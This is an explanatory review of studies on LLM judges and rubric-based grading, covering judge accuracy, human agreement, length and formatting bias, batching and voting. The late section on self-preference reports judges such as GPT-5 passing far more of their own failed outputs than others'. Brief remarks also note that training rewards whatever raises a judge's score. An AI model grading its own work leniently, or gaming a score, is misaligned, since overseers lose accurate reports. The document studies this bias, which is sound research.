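Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 pairs, each consisting of a model's output and a criterion. In 1,615 pairs, the output is a deep research report, and these reports average about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 pairs, the output is a coding transcript, which records everything a model wrote and did while working on a software project. The transcripts average about 49,400 tokens.

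Two groups of people independently marked every criterion as met or not met. They agreed in 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Peng and colleagues then tested 18 judges, none newer than spring 2026. Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, averaged across the categories of criteria.

| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
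| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The human reference is the average score of the two groups against the final labels. It slightly overstates human accuracy, because when both groups made the same mistake, that mistake became the final label. Gemini therefore compares with people on reports at least as well as the scores suggest, although its lead of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error.

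The average for coding combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the researchers' internal group. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and clearly worse than the hired annotators. The coding scores are also less precise, because only 145 coding criteria were unmet.

Most judges scored lower on logic and facts than on format. Excluding Llama 3.1 8B, which was close to guessing on reports, the judges averaged 93.8 on format, 90.4 on numbers, 88.8 on facts and 87.8 on logic. The best judge, Gemini, was an exception, scoring 95.7 on logic and 95.6 on format. The "facts" criteria mostly require the report to contain a particular piece of information. The judge sees only the question, the report and the criterion, so the test doesn't measure whether it can check the report against its sources.

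### Two common errors

Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations for wrong verdicts and found two main causes. The first is that judges accept text that meets only part of a criterion. In one case, a criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion instead.

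The second error is inventing extra requirements. One report correctly described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it because it didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard, wording the criterion didn't require.

Accepting partial fulfilment raises scores and inventing requirements lowers them, so a judge's average score can look right even if many of its verdicts are wrong. A judge can also err in different directions on different tasks. GPT-5.4 was often too lenient on reports but too strict on coding transcripts.

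The leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly made different mistakes. The average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion.

That conclusion may be too strong. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors that either judge made, the errors of two judges with these error rates would overlap by only about 4% by chance. An overlap of 16% is low enough for a panel of different judges to be useful, but it suggests that some criteria are hard for all of them.

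Judges can share far more errors on other tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three cheaper LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a program that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer. About 50% would have done so if the judges' errors were independent.

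This is partly because the comparison covers only Jev's most confident errors. The texts were also short, such as essays and chat replies, and most criteria used graded scales. For those scales, the researchers gave the judges rubrics they had written themselves, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of a different rubric.

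### What RuVerBench leaves out

Before labelling, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" without a date to check it against. They also removed criteria that depended on personal preference or combined several independent conditions.

Filtering out the ambiguous criteria makes sense for a test that needs correct answers, but it leaves out some of the difficulty of grading reports with the original rubrics, which still include those criteria. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could only guess on the missing 6%, its score of 94.7 would fall to about 92. The effect on report scores could be larger if those criteria carry a lot of weight. The filtering may also help explain why agreement is so much higher here than in ResearchRubrics, where macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with older judges.

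### HealthBench and disagreement between physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, includes ambiguous cases in its test of graders. The test contains 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 general criteria. The responses are much shorter than research reports.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians who assigned labels at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Their kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, far below the 0.81 for RuVerBench's annotators.

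Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the cause of these splits and found that differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding context to the test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because most of it was specific to the individual case and remained unexplained.

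Newer studies have found similar limits:

- Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the conversations to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians graded answers from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.
- *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two groups of physicians apply the criteria. Their average macro-F1 with each other was 0.77, and a GPT-5.1 judge reached about 0.76.

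Rao and Callison-Burch's more recent judges also had modest accuracy on a sample from HealthBench: 79.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 76.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 70.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the sample has the same share of met criteria as the full set, a program that marked every criterion as met would score about 77%. These figures are therefore a poor measure of how well the judges recognise unmet criteria.

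Agreement can be much higher when the judge is given the correct facts. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini received the relevant facts from patients' records and agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 criteria. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, and raw agreement can be misleading if most labels are the same. Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement on HealthBench comes from criteria that require medical judgment.

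The choice of grader also affects how high the scores are. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the average score on one set of diagnostic cases was 57% with Claude as the judge, 59% with GPT-5 and 74% with Gemini. Some researchers therefore keep an old grader so that results remain comparable. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) kept GPT-4.1 for HealthBench partly for this reason, but used GPT-5.4 for its successor, HealthBench Professional.

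### RubricEval and contested criteria

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 criteria for answers to ordinary instructions, which are usually shorter than reports. They selected the criteria in three steps:

1. Four models judged each answer against its whole checklist at once. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same models judged the remaining criteria one at a time. If all four now agreed, the criterion went into the Easy set.
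3. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments about the criteria that were still in dispute. If they agreed on a verdict, the criterion went into the Hard set.

The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the judges. All of them are now old.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
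| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |

Scores on the Hard set are low by design, because it contains only criteria that repeatedly divided four capable judges. The ranking is unfair, since o3 helped decide the labels and then came first. When people checked 160 labels from both sets, they agreed with 85% of them, so a perfect judge might still lose points on the rest. RubricEval is useful for finding judges that struggle with contested criteria, but its scores don't measure how often a judge would be wrong on a typical rubric.

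### Strict prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested ways to make a judge more accurate or cheaper, using six judges and a fifth of RuVerBench. One was a strict prompt that told the judge to answer yes only if the output met the criterion explicitly and completely. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points.

| Judge | Strict prompt, reports | Strict prompt, coding | Four criteria per call, reports | Five votes, reports | Five votes, coding |
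|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | −9.2 | −1.1 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.9 | +1.1 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | +2.8 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | +8.5 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | +11.8 | +0.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 |

The strict prompt made four of the six judges worse on reports. On coding, it helped the three weaker judges and hurt the three stronger ones, probably because the weaker judges had accepted too much, while the stronger ones started to reject adequate work. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, had one of the largest changes. The coding results are very noisy because this subset probably contains only about 30 unmet criteria. One changed verdict can therefore move a score by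 about two points.

Rewriting the criteria isn't a reliable fix either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

Batching means asking for verdicts on several criteria in one call. With four criteria per call, a rubric of 26 criteria needs seven calls instead of 26. On reports, the judges did about one point worse on average with four criteria per call than with one. With three per call, they did 3.5 points worse. The gap between these two results is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why three criteria should be harder than four.

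Batching lowered accuracy much more on the coding transcripts, where every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call. GLM-5.1's accuracy fell 35 points with five, which would put it at about the level of guessing. Checking several criteria at once is harder when the evidence is spread over tens of thousands of tokens. Formatting problems may also have contributed, because Peng and colleagues assigned a random verdict whenever their program couldn't read a reply.

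Pan and colleagues found that checking the whole checklist in one call also made judges less accurate on shorter answers. Balanced accuracy fell from 82.2% to 70.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 77.4% to 69.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. Their selection of criteria exaggerates this drop, though, because they kept only criteria on which models had disagreed when judging whole checklists, and the Easy set contains those that the same models then resolved when judging one criterion at a time.

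Repeated voting asks the same judge several times and takes the majority verdict. If the judge is right with probability p on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance that a majority of k votes is right (for odd k) is

P = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k votes. If p is 0.8, three votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to 90% and nine raise it to 98%. If p is 0.4, three votes lower it to 35% and nine lower it to 27%.

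Voting therefore corrects errors a judge makes occasionally but reinforces those it makes consistently. On coding, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria. For the other judges, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. On reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points, which may not justify paying for several calls.

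### What item errors do to a report's score

Errors on single criteria affect the total in a predictable way. Let a be the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and b the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula

expected score = (a + b − 1) × true score + (1 − b)

where both scores are shares of criteria met. If a judge accepts 95% of met criteria and rejects 90% of unmet ones, the expected score is 0.85 × the true score + 0.10. Differences between reports therefore shrink by a factor of 0.85. This judge overrates reports that meet less than two thirds of the criteria and underrates those that meet more.

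Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, of which report A meets 14 and report B meets 12. The expected scores are

A: 14 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.10 = 13.9

B: 12 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.10 = 12.2

The judge's errors shrink the true gap of 2 to 1.7 on average, but they also vary from report to report. If the errors are independent, each criterion adds a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 to a report's score if the report meets it and 0.90 × 0.10 if it doesn't. The variances of the two scores add up to about 2.5, so the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Under a normal approximation, the judge puts B ahead about 8% of the time, gives the reports equal scores about 14% of the time, and gets the order right the remaining 78% of the time.

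A judge's errors on one report are unlikely to be independent. The judge might misread a passage that matters for several criteria, or be more lenient with one report than with another. If the errors on a report's criteria have a correlation of 0.1, the chance that the judge ranks two reports in the wrong order rises from 8% to about 20%.

People have the same problem. In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers, and their total scores for each answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

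Averaging over many reports removes most of this noise. If A's system has the same true lead on every question and errors on different reports are independent, the standard deviation of the average gap falls from 1.6 criteria for one question to 0.16 for 100 questions. The expected gap stays at 1.7, so the judge would almost certainly rank the systems correctly.

Hisada and colleagues found a similar contrast between single verdicts and rankings. They graded 18 models with their adapted rubrics and with plain machine translations of the originals. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading. The two rankings still had a Kendall correlation of 0.82, which means they put about 91% of pairs of models in the same order.

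Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one system's style. Suppose B's system writes so confidently that the judge accepts 35% of its unmet criteria, but only 10% of A's. B's expected score is then 12 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.35 = 14.2, which is higher than A's 13.9 even though A's report is better. A larger test would make this wrong result look more certain. With one question, the judge would still often prefer A by chance, but with 400 it would put B's system first more than 99% of the time.

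*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal on short exam answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Two LLM judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, estimated that it was 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, because they were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's.

In principle, Lee and colleagues' formula can be reversed to correct a score:

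corrected score = (judge's score + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

This correction requires a sample of human labels to estimate a and b. It can't change the order of two systems if both get the same correction, and it can make a biased comparison worse. When Fiedler applied shared error rates to the biology scores, Gemma 3's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead. Anyone who compares two systems this way therefore needs human labels for reports from both.

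## Experiments with texts whose quality order is known

To compare rubric scores with overall preferences, researchers need a standard that is independent of both. For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues therefore created legal texts with a known quality order and checked which method recovered it.

### How JudgmentBench works

The 30 tasks come from a private test set made by Harvey, a legal AI company. One asks for a memo on how a merger affects employees' shares, another for a list of weaknesses in a court motion. Each task has an expert-written rubric with 2 to 26 criteria, some of which deduct points for faults such as invented facts. The experiment had three steps:

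1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece of work at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.
2. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so that no result would depend on one unusually good or bad text.
3. Practising attorneys, 51 in all, alternated between the two methods. On one task, an attorney scored three texts with the rubric, one from each level. On the next, the attorney compared three such texts in pairs and had to pick a winner each time.

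This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The published length ratios and gaps suggest that the texts were very roughly 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words long, from the lowest level to the highest.

Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences in quality subtle. When GPT-5.4 compared neighbouring levels, it preferred the higher one 69 and 67 times out of 100. Other ways of creating the levels gave up to 90% agreement, but the researchers did not want the comparisons to be too easy.

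### What the attorneys recovered

| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation with the intended order, by task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks on which "excellent" came out above "intermediate" | 57% | 97% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Ties count as half a correct judgment in the single-judgment figure for rubrics. The 95% interval for the difference between the methods is 0.49 to 1.02 for the correlation and 7 to 19 percentage points for single judgments, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

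Comparing texts in pairs saves less time as the number of texts grows. It was much faster than rubric scoring for three texts, but at the same speeds, comparing all 15 pairs of six texts would take about as long as scoring the six with the rubric. Researchers can save time by comparing only some of the pairs.

The attorneys also can't have read everything closely. Reading three texts of the estimated lengths at 250 words a minute would take almost 18 minutes, but a whole task typically took about 6 minutes with preferences and 14 with the rubric. Preferences were probably fast partly because the attorneys skimmed.

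### Why one gap is so much larger than the other

The correlation pools the judgments of about 17 attorneys per comparison before checking the order, while the percentage checks each judgment separately. Pooling turns a modest advantage into a large one. If 17 people vote independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time when each person is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% when each is right 54.2% of the time.

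The actual calculation is slightly different, since the researchers averaged the rubric scores and fitted a statistical model to the preferences, but the results are similar. The pooled preferences ordered a pair of levels correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair, and the pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%. Spearman's correlation widens the gap further because, with only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

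One attorney's preference can therefore be unreliable even though the correlation is 0.908. Two attorneys who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. This is close to the 55.7% we would expect if each independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). The two attorneys usually read different versions of the texts, which adds some noise, but anyone who has a single expert compare two memos should still expect reliability closer to the 66.9% than to the 0.908.

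Yang and colleagues point out that more rubric scores wouldn't necessarily help, because averaging can't correct criteria that reward something other than the intended quality.

### Why the rubrics barely separated the levels

When better and worse texts were compared on a single positive criterion, their scores tied about three quarters of the time. Between excellent and intermediate texts, the excellent text got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. When the scores differed, then, the excellent text scored higher only about 57% of the time.

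In a sample of 84 criteria from five rubrics, 80% matched one of the six qualities that the prompts varied. But most of the matching criteria concerned completeness, and a weaker text can mention every required point without analysing any of them well. The attorneys' scores were widely spread, so the problem wasn't that every text got full marks. Deductions don't explain it either, since removing them only raised the share of tasks on which the pooled scores put excellent above intermediate from 57% to 63%.

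### How much of the advantage is length

The higher-quality text was the longer one in 99.3% of the attorneys' comparisons. A program that always chose the longer text would therefore have scored higher than every attorney and LLM judge on this test. The attorneys didn't always choose the longer text, but length could still have influenced them.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the good and intermediate texts to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the attorneys then judged 300 pairs again. Their preference for the excellent text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they slightly favoured the text meant to be worse.

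The researchers split the original advantage with a simple model, in which L is the effect associated with length and Q is everything else:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original advantage is associated with length. The 95% interval for the remaining share is wide, from 6% to 57%. The estimate also assumes that rewriting changed only length, which is doubtful. A language model that has to write a longer memo will often add useful analysis, so some of the "worse" texts may have improved.

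Even so, this weakens the main result considerably. Under the model, attorneys would prefer the excellent text 57.0% of the time if length were balanced, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different samples, and nobody scored the lengthened texts with the rubrics, so the remaining advantage of preferences over rubric scores is unknown.

Another reason for doubt is that attorneys with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended text only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so the difference could be due to chance, but they may also give brevity more weight than it had in the prompts.

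### LLM judges on the same texts

Yang and colleagues tested eight LLM judges, and all of them recovered the intended order better with pairwise comparison than with the rubric. The table shows how often single judgments by five of these judges matched that order.

| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.9% | 70.2% |
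| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.6% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 89.0% |

A preference for long texts would also produce a high score in the last column, so the column is not a reliable ranking of judges. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, but its choices were also easier to predict from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the attorneys and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The two Claude models may also have been better at recognising levels written by another Claude model.

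GPT-5.4's poor result with the rubric has a specific cause. It gave better texts more positive points, but it also deducted more from them:

| GPT-5.4's average points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deductions | −1.9 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled scores rank the excellent text above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Longer texts have more room for errors, so some of the extra deductions may be justified. If they are, the intended order is partly wrong and the rubric is working correctly.

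### The legal review's objections

*SoK*, the October 2026 review of legal grading, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics but still recommends rubrics for exams. Its author, Sebastian Nagl, works on rubric judges and acknowledges that this may affect his reading of the evidence. JudgmentBench can answer some of *SoK*'s objections better than others.

The review's objection is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, when a real memo might be thorough but imprecise. Yang and colleagues have since tested mixed texts of this kind, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On 1,500 pairs, it recovered the intended order in 58% of cases with pairwise comparison and 45% with the rubric. The two methods were about as far apart on neighbouring levels in the original texts. This is a good partial answer to the objection, but no attorneys judged the mixed texts, and one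 text in each pair was still better on average. Real answers also differ in which legal issues they discuss, and Nagl expects rubrics to do well at judging that difference.

His complaint that nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers is stronger. When two attorneys scored the same text, their agreement was only moderate (0.44), which suggests that some criteria were unclear. These 30 rubrics recovered the order badly in the experiment, but better ones might succeed. Yang and colleagues have released the texts, so other researchers can test this.

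*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM grades with professors' grades on US law exams in four subjects. According to *SoK*, GPT-5's grades for 205 student scripts correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Pairwise comparison with the rubric did no better than ordinary rubric grading.

This contradicts JudgmentBench less than it seems to, because the two studies measure different things. The exam study used the professor's own grades as its standard, and a rubric lists what that professor rewards. Eric Posner, one of the researchers, explains in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that a more structured rubric brings the model closer to a particular professor's approach. The pairwise judge also had the rubric, so the study compares two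 ways of using a rubric and doesn't test preferences without one.

Experiments of this kind can't answer the remaining objection, which is that preferences don't serve every purpose of evaluation. A preference between two texts doesn't show whether either is good enough to pass, and it doesn't give a student reasons. Yang and colleagues accept this and suggest that rubrics may still be useful for diagnosis.

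### Removing a known piece of analysis

Another way to get a known order is to damage a finished report. The intact report should score higher, and the researchers know exactly what is missing from the damaged one. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with financial reports by AI research agents.

Their rubrics come from 3,079 Chinese financial reports by professional analysts. A language model picked out questions that recur in reports of the same type and split each into required results and yes-or-no checks. For an oil and gas producer, one question is what gives the firm an advantage over its peers. One required result is a comparison with named competitors, and a report that compares the firm only with the industry average gets zero for it. A question's score, from 0 to 1, is the average of the scores for its required results.

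For each of 30 reports, the researchers chose one question and deleted every passage that answered it. Two judges then graded each shortened report from the beginning. The table covers the 27 chosen questions that were in the final rubrics.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the question before deletion | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Score after deletion | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Questions on which the score fell | 20 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
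| Average change on unaffected questions | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Average change when regrading an intact report | 0.025 | 0.029 |

Scores fell sharply on questions that used the deleted passages, while scores on the other questions changed about as much as they do when a judge grades the same report twice. Adding 40% irrelevant or duplicated text had no detectable effect on the total score, although the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 points out of 100.

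The effect on the report's total score is much harder to see. Each type of report has about nine questions, so losing this much on one of them lowers the total by roughly 3 to 6 points out of 100. Wang and colleagues estimate that random variation in the grading has a standard deviation of about 4 points per report. Readers could therefore easily miss the loss of an entire analysis if they saw only the total, but would probably notice it in the separate question scores.

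### Smaller changes

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) introduced false statements into copies of 750 reports by replacing three to five facts, such as names and dates. The original report scored higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs when the rubrics were built from specific evidence, compared with 86.8% when they were written from the question alone. Rubrics built from evidence can include the correct date, for example, which makes a wrong one easy to find.

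Overall scores react much less to small changes. *Super Research* (2026) removed one to three key facts from 120 reports or added one to three relevant ones. A plain LLM judge's score moved in the right direction in only 14.8% to 22.2% of cases, compared with 57.4% to 79.6% for the benchmark's own graph-based metric. A score that moved at random would be right about half the time, so the plain judge's score probably didn't move in most cases. That may be reasonable for a report with hundreds of facts, but it means the score can't be relied on to detect a particular omission.

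LLM judges may also miss changes in how strongly a text makes a claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on minimal edits whose effect human annotators had agreed on. The judges' verdicts were very stable when only the style changed (0.945) but responded weakly to changes in substance (0.319). They usually detected when a claim was made broader, but largely missed when its conclusion was made stronger. In a research report, such an edit could change "may reduce deaths" to "reduces deaths".

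### Finding omissions and ranking quality

A rubric can be good at detecting missing content and still rank complete texts badly. Suppose two memos identify a clause that limits a seller's liability, but only one explains that the clause would leave the client unable to recover most of a likely loss. A criterion that only requires identifying the clause gives both memos full marks. Deleting the passage from either memo lowers its score, as it should. RubricAtlas tests how scores respond to deletions like this, while JudgmentBench mostly tests whether they reflect differences in quality between complete texts.

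More demanding criteria could reward the better explanation, but judges seem to apply them less consistently. For this reason, Wang and colleagues score completeness separately from the quality of the argument. Their two judges agreed well on whether required content was present, with a kappa of 0.71. The judges also looked for ten kinds of flaw, such as overstated causes and missing steps in the reasoning, and the median kappa for these was 0.16 and the highest 0.29. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because flaws were rarer than missing content and the rules didn't define terms like "overstated". Even on missing content, the judges agreed less with a person than with each other. One of the researchers, a finance graduate student, checked 300 of the content verdicts without seeing the judges' answers, and kappa with the two judges was 0.49 and 0.43. However, the researchers had deliberately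 included many cases on which the judges disagreed.

For now, rubrics look more useful for identifying what a report lacks, and pairwise comparison for choosing between reports that cover the same material, provided someone checks whether the judge prefers longer texts. A judge could also compare two texts on each criterion and give its reasons, which would keep some of the advantages of both methods. *SoK* lists such comparisons, anchored to a fixed standard, as untested for legal answers.

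## Experiments that alter irrelevant features or train systems to raise the score

By one estimate, length accounted for about two thirds of the attorneys' preference for the better texts in JudgmentBench. Length can also affect LLM judges' scores, as can other things that shouldn't, such as the phrasing of a criterion or which model wrote the text. These influences matter more when developers train a system on the judge's scores, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

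### Length, spelling and formatting

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three existing collections into 1.3 million human preferences between two answers to the same question. The answers are explanations of several sentences, and most are far shorter than a research report. Nearly all the preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. An answer is treated as better if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. Users also upvote jokes and popular opinions, so these preferences are a noisy measure of quality.

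For about 5,000 of these pairs, the researchers scored both answers on nine features: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts people's choice from a weighted sum of the differences:

log-odds that people prefer A = w₀ + w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w₉(a₉ − b₉)

where the a's and b's are the two answers' feature scores. This formula was right on 68.3% of the test pairs. GPT-4o was right on 69.4%, Llama 4 Scout on 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 68.3%, so the formula did about as well as three LLM judges, all of which are now old.

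The formula may favor longer answers, although Jahan and colleagues describe it as free of length bias. Language models scored six of its nine features, including coherence and completeness, which have the largest weights (0.59 and 0.41), and those models may give longer answers more credit for completeness. Factuality has a weight of only 0.05, perhaps because voters seldom check facts or because the factuality scores are unreliable.

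The LLM judges leaned towards longer answers more than people did. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 test pairs, choosing the longer answer in 248 of them and the shorter one in 171. It therefore chose the longer answer 77 more times than people did, or in about 6% of all test pairs. The same calculation gives about 5% for Gemini and 2% for Llama.

The researchers also altered the answers with two programs designed to fool text classifiers. When one program replaced important words with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.6% of its original value. When the other introduced small spelling errors, accuracy fell by 10.7%, from about 69% to 62%. The second drop may not be a fault in the judge, because people might also have marked down an answer with misspelt key words, and the human labels still referred to the original text.

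The evidence on formatting is mixed. Judges without a rubric did poorly on RubricBench, where the worse answer is often longer or more neatly formatted. But in the experiment with minimal edits, changing only the style hardly affected the verdicts. Formatting may matter most when the answers also have differences in substance that are hard for the judge to assess.

### Judges that grade their own answers

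Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models grade one another's answers and their own. Two of their three test sets have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench runs tests on computer code. For each judge, they calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

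A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows five of the judges, all now old.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio on code is so high because it marked as passed 38.0% of the tests its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that other models' code had failed. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because the ratio was still 5.45 when the researchers used only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed.

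Some of this may be a blind spot rather than favouritism, though either would make the score too high. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming task, it will probably misunderstand it the same way when it checks the code.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than expected from its general strictness, a difference that could easily change a ranking. The reference standard was a majority vote of five models, because no program can check medical advice.

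Pombal and colleagues found significantly less self-preference with rubric grading than with pairwise comparison, but about as much as with a single overall score. They report the difference from pairwise comparison only in a plot, for nine open-weight models on IFEval. To save money, they didn't run GPT-5 or the Claude models in the other formats, so the size of the reduction for those judges is unknown. The judge saw the same criteria in every format, so the comparison shows the effect of giving a verdict on each criterion, not the effect of having a rubric.

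Grading one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than grading all criteria at once, and more reasoning didn't reduce it. A majority vote of five judges lowered the self-preference ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18, which is still substantial. On HealthBench, the average ratio rose from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 1.10 for the longest quarter. Research reports are longer than these answers, so the effect on them could be larger.

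### The wording and order of criteria

Some of a judge's verdicts can be predicted without seeing the answer being judged. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B grade answers from four small models against HealthBench's criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone. On criteria held back from training, its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They found a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, whose criteria are for deep research reports.

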